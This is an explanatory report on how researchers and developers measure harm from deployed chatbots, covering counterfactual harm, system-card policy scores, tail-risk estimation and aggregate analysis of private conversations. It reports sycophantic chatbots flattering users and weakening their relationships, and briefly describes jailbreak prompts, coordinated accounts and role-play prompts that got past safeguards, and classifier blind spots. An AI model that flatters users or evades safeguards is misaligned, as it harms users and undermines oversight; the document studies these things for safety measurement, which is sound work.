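# Measuring the Harm That Deployed Language Models Cause

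## Defining realized harm and what would show it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by training on a large amount of text. Most users encounter one as a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, and use it to write code, look things up and decide what to do about their health, jobs and relationships. Developers usually check a model's safety by writing down how it should behave, collecting a sample of its replies and reporting the share that complies. This share, the policy score, describes only the replies, so showing whether they left anybody worse off requires separate evidence about people.

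Realized harm is a loss that has happened to a person or group and would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without the model. Researchers can often observe the loss but never what would have happened without the model, which causes most of the difficulty in measuring harm.

### From a reply to a consequence

In an invented case, a lonely man's girlfriend has cancelled dinner twice, and he asks a chatbot what it means. The chatbot replies that she is not treating him with respect and that he deserves better (the output). He becomes more convinced that she is in the wrong (the belief). He sends her a bitter message instead of calling her (the action). A month later they have split up and he spends his weekends alone (the consequence). Each step could have failed to lead to the next. He might have shrugged off the reply, believed it and done nothing, or sent the message and been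 forgiven.

Conversation logs record what a model said across very large numbers of conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a language model to sort and grade conversations so that researchers did not need to read them. The study started with a million conversations, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found roughly 38,000 in which someone wanted personal guidance. Of these, 12 percent were about relationships. The grader marked a quarter of the relationship conversations, a little over 1,100, as sycophantic, meaning that Claude agreed with or praised the user too readily. But a log contains only the user's account of the relationship, and it ends when the user closes the window. Anthropic acknowledges that the transcripts could not show whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, whom people would have asked instead, or how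 they acted afterwards.

Researchers have to ask users what they believe to find out whether a chatbot has changed their beliefs. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed users' actions or did not. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right. Their willingness to apologize or otherwise mend things was about half a point lower. In the version published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported the same pattern in three experiments with 2,405 participants. This is fairly good evidence that flattering output changes beliefs and intentions, but a lower willingness to make amends does not show that a conflict actually went unresolved.

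*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people acted on a model's advice. In this trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, 2,302 people talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it, though they may have misremembered or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The advice was also unusually safe because a filter blocked potentially harmful replies, which the researchers put at 0.09 percent of the total, before anyone saw them. The trial shows that people act on mostly sound advice, but not what happens to people who act on bad advice.

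Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found a consequence close to the lonely man's in a three-week study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to have no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real-life social contacts than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). If this is a harm, it is small on average and lies in how people felt about their social contacts, since they spent no less time with others.

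The main kinds of evidence enter the chain at different places:

- A policy score grades outputs against written rules and covers the first link alone.
- Aggregate usage analysis, the method behind Anthropic's figures, summarizes many private conversations by machine so that analysts see group patterns and not the conversations.
- User-outcome studies question or track people over time, and can reach beliefs, actions and consequences.
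- Randomized experiments let chance decide who uses which chatbot, or none, so that researchers can attribute a later difference between the groups to the chatbot.
- Incident reports start from the far end, with a harm or near miss that somebody noticed and connected to an AI system.

A developer who reads a policy score as a measure of consequences is using it as a surrogate, a measurement that is easier to obtain than the outcome that matters and is used in its place. This works only if the assumed links between the score and the consequences are real.

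### Compared with what would have happened

Relationships often end, and couples in trouble are the most likely to look for advice. The man's breakup counts as realized harm only if the couple would have stayed together, or parted less painfully, had he not used the chatbot. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) express this idea mathematically in *Counterfactual harm*. They call it the most widely accepted definition of harm, under which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it.

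Philosophers do dispute it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) sets it beside causal accounts, which ask, roughly, whether an event brought about something bad for the person. The two come apart if the man's brother would have given him the same poor advice. On the comparative definition the chatbot then did no harm, because the relationship was doomed either way, though it was the chatbot's reply that he acted on. A court assigning blame might prefer the causal account. For someone who wants to know how many fewer losses there would be without the model, the comparison is the thing to measure, and it leads to a simple formula:

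attributable cases = number exposed × (risk with the model − risk without it)

Risk here means the share of people to whom the event happens within a stated period. Suppose 100,000 lonely users ask a chatbot about their relationships, 6 percent of them split up within three months, and 5 percent would have split up without the chat. The attributable cases are 100,000 × (0.06 − 0.05) = 1,000 of the 6,000 breakups.

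Researchers can count the 6 percent, but they have to estimate the 5 percent from other people, who may differ from the users. If couples in trouble are more likely to consult a chatbot and more likely to separate, users will separate more often than non-users even if the chatbot has no effect. Confounding occurs when a difference between people affects both their use and their outcome, and so looks like an effect of use.

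In the British trial, people who followed the chatbot's personal advice had gained more in well-being by the follow-up than people who ignored it. The advice may not have caused the difference, because in the control group, people who followed a suggestion about their hobbies showed at least as large an advantage over those who did not. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who are ready to change something in their lives may both follow advice and feel better, regardless of how good the advice is.

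Asking users to make the comparison does not solve this problem. In the interviews reported in *From Content to Strategy* (2026), one person who used AI for relationship advice said of the relationship that "at least it hasn't made it worse", and half of the interviewees thought AI had really helped. They may be right, but none of them experienced what would have happened without AI.

Random assignment deals with confounding, because chance spreads the troubled couples evenly across the groups, but researchers must still choose what to compare. Everyone in the British trial talked to a chatbot, so it measured the effect of discussing personal problems rather than hobbies and provides little evidence about the effect of using a chatbot at all. Ibrahim and colleagues found the drop in social satisfaction by comparing a sycophantic model with a neutral one. That comparison suits a developer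 choosing between two versions, but a parent deciding whether to allow any chatbot needs a comparison with no chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) concluded from a five-day trial with 992 people that seeking advice from AI can alter how willing people say they are to seek it from humans. All three groups used a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show how that willingness would have changed without one.

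### What an average can hide

The 1,000 attributable breakups are a net figure. The chatbot may have ended 1,000 relationships and saved none, or ended 3,000 and saved 2,000. In both cases 6,000 couples break up instead of 5,000, so the formula gives the same answer.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studies the share of people whom a change leaves worse off than they would have been without it, and proves that even unlimited data from a perfect experiment can generally only set upper and lower limits on that share. In the invented case, the chatbot ended at least 1,000 relationships (the net excess) and at most 6,000 (every breakup that occurred). In Kallus's example, the average effect is zero, but the change harms a quarter of the population and helps another quarter, because each person's outcomes with and without the change are like two separate coin tosses.

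Knowing more about the users can tighten the limits. Suppose half of the 100,000 have no close friends, and the chatbot raises their risk of a breakup from 4 to 8 percent. In the other half, it lowers the risk from 6 to 4 percent. The overall figures are still 5 and 6 percent, but we now know that the chatbot caused at least 2,000 breakups among users without close friends, twice the earlier minimum.

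Richens and colleagues argue that harm matters even when the overall outcome is the same. Their example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One drug cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Under either drug 80 percent survive, but the second kills one patient in ten who would have lived without it, and doctors prefer the first. Benefit and harm can also reach the same person by different routes. A chatbot might comfort a lonely man tonight and, by doing so, make him less inclined to ring a friend tomorrow. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) treats this possibility formally.

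Besides averages, the British researchers counted the people whose answers to short questionnaires on depression and anxiety had worsened by the follow-up, either past a clinical threshold or by a clinically meaningful amount. This was about 6 to 8 percent of every group, including the controls. The figure would have looked alarming without a control group, but because the controls worsened at a similar rate, the best estimate of attributable cases is close to zero. That estimate is rough. If the nine groups were of similar size, there were about 250 controls, and a rate of 7 percent in a group that small has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The one-point rise that produced 1,000 cases in the example above would be too small to detect. Equal rates are also compatible with the chatbot making some people worse while preventing others from getting worse.

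### Potential, victims and denominators

A flattering reply to a lonely man has harm potential, meaning it has features that make harm possible, whether or not any followed. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) draws a similar distinction between AI "incidents", where harm occurred, and "hazards", where it could. In practice, potential harm can get counted as realized harm. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 publicly reported incidents and assumed the worst when a report left it unclear whether anyone had suffered. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the case as though the decision had been wrong.

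One objection is that some conduct is harmful whatever its consequences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) argues that manipulation always does "process harm", because it bypasses a person's reasoning, and may also do "outcome harm". One can accept this and still count manipulative replies separately from the people who lost something because of them, since the first number doesn't measure the second. The researchers also note that inflicting real harm on participants would be indefensible, so their experiments measured small changes in belief and behaviour. Evidence about the gravest consequences has to come from other sources.

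The person harmed may not be the user. The girlfriend who received the bitter message had never opened the chatbot. Society can be harmed too, for instance if many people stop asking one another for advice, though no single conversation would show it. In most of the incidents that Li and colleagues examined, the harm fell on people or groups who had not used the system, such as companies defrauded with faked voices of their executives. Their study covered image, audio and video systems as well as text. They warn that sensational cases like deepfakes may be over-reported and that slow-building harms seldom enter incident databases, so the true proportions could be quite different. Chat logs, by contrast, are biased toward harm to users, because the user is the only person in them.

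Counting also requires distinguishing prevalence from new cases. If 30 percent of a chatbot's users are lonely in March, that prevalence may mean only that lonely people like chatbots. The formula uses new cases, which are people who were not lonely at the start of a period and became lonely during it.

A measure of realized harm also needs a denominator, the number of uses or users among which the cases arose. Fifty reported breakups would be alarming among 1,000 users but negligible among ten million. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to ask companies for user numbers and volume of use, and to link them to records of incidents and impacts. The rate also depends on the unit counted. In the British trial, 0.09 percent of replies were potentially harmful, but without the filter those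 same replies would have reached 0.96 percent of participants, a figure more than ten times as high.

### Questions to settle before measuring

A measure of harm needs to specify the harm, who suffers it, the comparison, and the time period. A breakup is not necessarily a harm, since leaving a cruel partner is a gain; a rise in loneliness is closer to what people fear. A questionnaire sent only to a man who uses a chatbot will miss any harm to his girlfriend. His outcome could be compared with what would have happened if he had used no chatbot, used a blunter one, or taken his brother's advice. The time period also affects the result. In the British trial, people who had discussed personal problems felt worse immediately afterwards than people who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had gone two to three weeks later. A study that ended the same day would have found a harm, and one that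 ended after three weeks could still miss a friendship that weakens over a year. Among adults who live alone and ask a chatbot about their relationships, for example, a study could estimate how many more become severely lonely within six months than would have done so with a version that flatters them less.

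## Scoring outputs against a written policy

A developer who must decide this week whether to release a new model has time to score its outputs against a written policy, but not to run a six-month study of loneliness. The score depends heavily on how the developer worded the rules and chose the conversations.

### From a rule to a percentage

Suppose a developer worries that its chatbot encourages lonely people to give up on their friends. Scoring the chatbot takes five steps:

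1. Write the policy. "Don't encourage dependence" leaves too much to the grader. Two strangers could apply "don't offer yourself as a replacement for friends or family" in much the same way.
2. Choose the conversations. The developer can write test prompts, which gives plenty of examples of a rare situation, or sample real traffic, which shows how often the situation comes up.
3. Have a grader, either a person or a language model, label each reply. Laboratories often use a model for this and bring in experts for smaller samples.
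4. Check the grader. People label some of the same replies independently, and the developer counts how often the labels match.
5. Report the violation rate with its uncertainty. For v violations among n replies, the rate is p = v/n and the 95 percent margin is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Forty violations in 2,000 replies give a rate of 2 percent, plus or minus 0.6 percentage points. That margin accounts only for sampling error, so it would be about as narrow even if the grader had missed half the violations or the test prompts had looked nothing like what lonely people write.

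### How laboratories report their scores

Developers publish most of these scores in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Its main figure is the harmless response rate, the share of prompts for which the model gave no help with the requested harm. With no added instructions, the model scored 94.67 percent (± 0.73). Anthropic's consumer site, claude.ai, puts a set of instructions called a system prompt before every conversation. With that prompt, the model scored 99.53 percent (± 0.08). The same model therefore failed about eleven times as often without the system prompt.

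A model that refused everything would score 100 percent, so laboratories also test models on harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects. Fable 5.1 refused none of these without the system prompt and 0.34 percent with it. Users may see more refusals, because Anthropic ran the tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards on an earlier version triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests.

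Scores also depend on how strict the policy is. Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored almost two points lower than Claude Opus 5, the previous release, mostly because of requests about illegal drugs. In one test it refused to name a dose for an injection but described how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades conservatively on purpose, and counted many replies as failures for their procedural detail even though they discouraged drug use. Advice on safer injection might prevent an infection in someone who is going to inject anyway, so a lower score here could go with less harm. The same doubt applies to the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, where the model also scored slightly below Opus 5, again mainly on illegal substances.

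Longer conversations can produce much lower scores than single prompts. On single prompts about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 without the system prompt gave harmless replies 99.30 percent of the time. For the longer tests, Anthropic's policy experts write a persona, aims and tactics for an imaginary user, and another Claude model plays the part. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in only 60 percent (± 14) of these conversations, or 94 percent (± 7) with the system prompt. Part of the drop may arise because each turn is another chance to fail. A model that behaves well in 95 percent of its turns, each independent of the others, gets through ten turns without a lapse only 60 percent of the time. The simulated users also push harder than a single prompt can. The wide margin suggests that the test was small. If it is a 95 percent interval, about 50 independent conversations would produce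 it.

OpenAI's main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions break none of the company's safety policies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies it to conversations from production data that OpenAI chose because its existing models did not yet handle them well. Using hard cases leaves room to measure improvement in later models, but the resulting error rate doesn't represent ordinary use, as OpenAI warns.

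### OpenAI's report on people in distress

The difference between hard tests and ordinary use is important in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. It published estimates of how many users showed signs of distress and measures of how well the model replied to them.

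| Measure | What it describes | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | Users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages showing signs | Messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Compliance on hard test cases, before and after the update | Outputs | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Fall in non-compliant replies in real traffic | Outputs | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
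| Fall in undesired replies compared with the older GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Outputs | 39% | 52% | 42% |

Only the first row counts people. It implies that about 1,500 of every million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure measures how common those signs are in what users typed, so it cannot show whether the chatbot made any of them better or worse. Adding the three groups together would count some users more than once. The suicide figure for messages also uses a broader definition than the one for users, because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts as well as explicit plans. OpenAI describes all these estimates as provisional and notes that small changes in measurement can move the result a lot when something is this rare.

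The remaining rows are about the model's replies. The fall in non-compliant replies in real traffic looks the most relevant to users, but OpenAI gave no starting rate. A 65 percent fall could take the rate from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. The test scores can't supply the starting rate, because OpenAI picked those cases for their difficulty. So nobody can work out from the published figures how many people in a crisis received a non-compliant reply in a given week, and even that number wouldn't show how many of them came to harm.

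The improvement also varies with the measure. On the psychosis and mania test, failures fell from 73 percent to 8 percent, a drop of almost 90 percent. In real traffic the drop was 65 percent, and clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39 percent fewer undesired replies. These results are compatible because the conversations and graders differed, and the clinicians' comparison also used a different earlier model. Still, the psychosis and mania test probably overstates the improvement, because a developer who builds a test around the old model's failures gives an advantage to a new model with different weaknesses. Similarly, OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra card that its older models did worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, partly because the prompts had been written to defeat those models.

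OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, reports scores from language-model graders. Its figures for psychosis and mania and for emotional reliance match those in the main report. For self-harm, the main report gives a single score, which rose from 77 to 91, while the addendum gives separate scores for a test on users' intent (87.4 percent before the update, 93.3 after) and a test on requests for instructions (80.5 and 89.0). The addendum's graders checked only that a reply contained nothing the policy forbids. The main report refers to compliance with desired behaviour, which may be a stricter standard, since a cold, unhelpful reply to a suicidal user could fail it and still pass the addendum's check.

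How far should anyone trust the labels? Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI, and agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Take 74 percent as the observed figure. If each clinician marks half the replies as undesirable, two clinicians labelling at random would agree 50 percent of the time, and κ is 0.48. If each marks a fifth as undesirable, chance agreement is 68 percent and κ is only 0.19. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but did not publish the share of replies that clinicians marked down, so readers can't tell which case is closer.

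Clinicians can disagree without being careless, since there may be more than one defensible way to answer a frightened person. A 97 percent compliance score means that the automated grader found 97 percent of the replies consistent with OpenAI's written guide. If two experts disagree on about one reply in four, the score cannot also mean that any given clinician would approve of 97 percent of them.

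### Violations too rare to count

A model that violates the policy once in a million replies will do so about once a day if it gets a million requests a day. Ordinary testing is very unlikely to catch a violation this rare. If a tester samples n replies and finds no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. After a thousand replies with no violations, for example, the rate could still be as high as about one in 333.

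In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly harmful questions to five small open models. They first had each model answer every question once, choosing the most likely word at each step. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the questions. The researchers then drew 10,000 answers to every question, letting the wording vary at random as it does in normal use, and the same model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the questions. For many questions, the chance of a harmful answer is tiny but above zero, and a test that samples one answer per question will usually record it as zero.

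Drawing 10,000 answers to every question is expensive. The researchers avoid most of the cost with importance sampling, a statistical method that makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so:

1. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and add the average difference back in while the model is writing. This turns it into a version that gives harmful answers far more often.
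2. They draw answers from the unsafe version and have a grader mark the harmful ones.
3. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe version.

In symbols, for k answers drawn from the unsafe version:

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [p(answer) / q(answer)] × h(answer)

Here p is the probability that the original model writes the answer, q is the probability that the unsafe version does, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the original model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it half the time, each appearance gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version will be harmful, so the estimated risk is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which is correct. Five hundred answers from the original model would most likely contain no harmful ones.

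Real answers have different weights, and the estimate becomes erratic if the unsafe version writes things the original hardly ever would. Blending the two versions keeps the sampled answers closer to what the original would write, and the original can also take over after the opening words. The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

The method needs access to the model's internal activity and word probabilities, so an outside auditor with only a chat window cannot use it. It also estimates the risk for only one exact question. Angell and colleagues found that innocuous rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so they also use a set of old questions to predict average and worst-case risk for new ones. The grader must also be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, false alarms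 will outnumber real violations ten to one when the true rate is one in 10,000.

### What the grader knows about the user

Whether a reply is safe can depend on who receives it. Telling a man that he deserves better than his girlfriend may be good advice if she hits him, but bad advice if she has only cancelled dinner twice. A grader who sees only the reply and a short question has to imagine a typical user.

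In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much an answer's safety score changes when the grader knows the user's circumstances. They took questions about health and personal finance, modelled on Reddit posts and free of personal details, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might be in debt, chronically ill and isolated. A language model then graded every answer for safety on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a user with a client's profile.

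For the generic user, the answers scored about 5, or "safe" on the scale. Scores for clients with low vulnerability were the same or slightly higher. For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", on both health and financial questions and for all three models. Scores for clients with medium vulnerability dropped by about a point on health questions and barely changed on financial ones.

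In a second study, the researchers tested whether users would get safer answers if they mentioned their circumstances. They added up to five personal details at a time to the questions, using either those that professionals considered most relevant to safety or those that ordinary users expected to disclose. Neither set of details closed the gap between the two kinds of grading.

The direction of this result is easy to believe, but its size is much less certain. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 model as the grader and did not formally validate it against human experts. They find it somewhat reassuring that the pattern held across three models and two subjects. But o3 produced all of those scores, so the same pattern would have appeared if it scored any answer lower once the profile mentioned debt or illness. Having doctors and financial advisers grade a sample of the answers with and without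 the client profiles would help test this. Even then, the clients would be fictional, so lower scores would show only a greater potential for harm to vulnerable people.

Danger can also build up over many messages. The GPT-6 Astra card includes conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI tests the model on these with and without a safeguard that gathers warning signs across a user's conversations. Extra context could make a chatbot needlessly cautious with other users, so OpenAI also tested how the safety summaries it uses to carry that context affect everyday chats. Replies stayed broadly comparable, and users had no meaningful preference between the versions with and without the summaries.

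### Doctors as graders

Medical answers seem easier to score because experts know what a good one contains. In *How appropriate are ChatGPT-5's answers to acne questions?*, a panel of dermatologists rated answers that ChatGPT gave in Turkish. Most of the panel judged about two-thirds of them appropriate. The answers did well on skin care and nutrition, but markedly worse on diagnosis and medication. Dermatologists rejected answers mainly because the information was misleading or the language too technical to follow, and less often because the answer left out the risks. All these faults count equally as "inappropriate", though their consequences could be quite different. A patient who can't understand an answer may ask a pharmacist, while one who believes a misleading answer may take the wrong drug.

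The rule for combining the experts' votes can change the result even more. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, three physicians from the relevant specialty judged each of 100 answers from an older version of ChatGPT. For 15 answers, one of the three physicians flagged potential harm, and for one more answer, two did. The rate of potentially harmful answers is therefore 16 percent if one objection is enough and 1 percent if it takes a majority. Patients found the flagged answers as useful and empathetic as the rest, which suggests that they would not have noticed the problem.

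Neither set of ratings measures whether a patient believed an answer, changed treatment because of it, saw a doctor anyway, or would otherwise have taken worse advice from a relative.

### Why score outputs at all

Scoring is fast enough for a developer to repeat on every new version. In August 2026 OpenAI published results for six versions of its models on the same set of hard cases. On one self-harm test, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 84.4 percent at first, 87.5 percent after an update in May and 93.7 percent after another in June. A study that followed users for six months could not have finished between those updates. Scores are comparable only within a single table, because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and test cases over time and advises against comparing scores from different system cards.

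Outputs can also be scored before release. Anthropic's experts read Fable 5.1's conversations about self-harm and noticed that the model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, even while discouraging it. Before launch, the company added an instruction to the claude.ai system prompt against describing self-harm as effective, which partly fixed the problem.

A bad reply is also much easier to trace to the model than a bad outcome is. When a relationship ends, the chatbot is one possible cause among many. But if two versions of a model get the same prompts and instructions, and one gives harmful replies far more often over many samples, the difference lies in the models. Engineers can read the failed replies and try to correct whatever produced them.

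Finally, scoring outputs against a policy can identify a problem before anyone is hurt. If a chatbot explains suicide methods to people who ask for them, its developer has enough reason to stop it without waiting to learn whether anyone has died. This argument is strongest when a reply could lead directly to injury. It is weaker when a chatbot is a little too warm towards a lonely man, because the people who wrote the policy were guessing how such warmth would affect him over several months. A cooler reply that scores better might leave him lonelier.

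## Analysing private conversations in aggregate

Scores on test prompts depend on what a developer thought to test. Real conversations show how people use a chatbot, but they contain private details about illnesses, debts and quarrels, and there are too many for people to read. In aggregate usage analysis, a language model reads them instead. The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study the use of Claude (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, but most of the research on it uses the older name.

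### From a conversation to a cluster

Suppose the lonely man asks Claude why his girlfriend keeps cancelling dinner. Clio would process his conversation along with perhaps a million others:

1. Extract facets. A facet is a question that the system answers about every conversation. A simple program can count the messages, but a language model has to answer a question like "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" It writes at most two sentences, without names or other identifying details. Here it might write that the user wanted help understanding a partner who cancels plans.
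2. Turn the answers into numbers. A second model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, in such a way that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. A question about a distant husband would land close to the man's even if the two had few words in common.
3. Group the embeddings. An algorithm called k-means starts with k centres, assigns every embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. The aim is to make Σ‖x − c‖² small, where x is an embedding and c is the centre of its group. For a large sample, k can run to many thousands.
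4. Describe the clusters. A larger model reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from a cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a short title and a two-sentence description that set the cluster apart. The man's might be called "Interpret a romantic partner's mixed signals".
5. Build a hierarchy. The model proposes broader categories for similar clusters, merges duplicates, places each cluster in the category that fits best, and renames the categories to match their contents. With three levels, 1,000 clusters might become 100 and then 10.

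An analyst can browse the result as a map or a tree and colour it by another facet, such as language or the share of requests that Claude refused. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a policy about. The analysis is also cheap, at an estimated $49 for 100,000 conversations in 2024.

But the clusters are partly arbitrary. K-means returns as many groups as the analyst asks for, and Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as varying continuously rather than falling into separate types. The man's conversation could count as relationship advice or as loneliness, depending on where the algorithm places the boundary.

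Clio protects privacy at four points:

- The model that summarizes each conversation has instructions to omit private information.
- The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
- The model that describes the clusters has instructions to omit private information too.
- Another model reads the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

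Private information includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Tamkin and colleagues tested the layers on 5,000 conversations, using a model to grade how identifying the text was at each stage. The model found private information in about 10 percent of the raw conversations, 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. It had correctly classified 98 percent of 1,237 test examples. The team had made the private examples by inserting invented personal details into harmless descriptions, so the result shows that the model catches such details when nobody is trying to hide them.

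### How well the clusters match the conversations

To check the clusters against known topics, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages across 20 broad topics. Clio grouped the conversations without seeing their topics, then matched each group to the topic that fitted best. It put 94 percent of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing.

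On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell from 94 to 84 percent. The lower figure is more relevant for studying harm. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that Claude was evasive, both when it wrote the conversations and when it summarized them. Some of the harmful topics also overlapped. Real conversations could well be harder to sort than either set, since people change subjects and leave things unsaid.

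The researchers also read 200 real conversations and judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary tended to keep the most harmful request and leave out the others. If a man spends an hour on his tax return and then asks how to get back at his girlfriend, the data might include only the second request.

These results are about topics. To study harm, a researcher would also want to know whether a reply was sycophantic or a user was in distress, which is harder to judge. In the closest test, Claude and human reviewers rated how concerning each of the 200 conversations was on a scale of 1 to 5. The rank correlation was 0.84, so they put the conversations in a similar order. Claude could still have rated every conversation a point too high, which could inflate a count of the concerning ones.

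### Abuse that a single conversation does not reveal

Anthropic's safety staff used Clio to find a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations individually broke Anthropic's rules, so a grader reading them one at a time would have passed them all. Anthropic removed the accounts because the coordination between them was a violation. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. A third investigation found accounts reselling access to Claude.

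The staff also used Clio to look for problems they had not predicted. They ran it in October 2024, after Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and in the months before that year's US elections. Anthropic prohibits ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, and this made up most of the election-related activity they removed.

A third use was to check other safeguards. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that automatically flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often these flagged each cluster with how concerning Claude rated it, and found a correlation of 0.71. Where the two disagreed, the classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how strong monsters are in combat. They often missed translations of sexually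 explicit text, and they flagged only 31 percent of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison assumes that Claude's ratings are correct, so it would not reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

All of this is evidence of misuse or faulty safeguards, but it doesn't show how many people were harmed. Clio analyses only conversations, and its developers say it cannot observe what happens as a result of them. The spam accounts may have cluttered search results, for example, but Clio can't show whether anyone was misled.

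For safety work, Anthropic also removes some of the privacy protections. It turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts. They may then read conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged. Outside researchers get the protected version, which is less able to detect a small group of people doing something dangerous.

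### Letting outsiders ask the questions

A company that studies its own product chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publish. Anthropic (2026) tried to reduce this problem by letting three outside groups design their own studies. The groups were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude's consumer chatbot, and METR studied Claude Code, a programming tool.

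Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the details. The researchers never saw a conversation. They wrote the facets, Anthropic ran them, and Anthropic's staff read every open-ended cluster before passing on the results. The contracts limited Anthropic's review to users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. On grounds of accuracy, Anthropic requested corrections to how the researchers had described the tool. Otherwise the researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company, and Anthropic released the data they had received.

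| Group | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters about misuse but withheld those that described how people had got around its safeguards. The gap is small, but someone studying successful misuse would be missing some of the most relevant conversations. The Oxford figure also leaves out a facet that Anthropic removed because it suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions.

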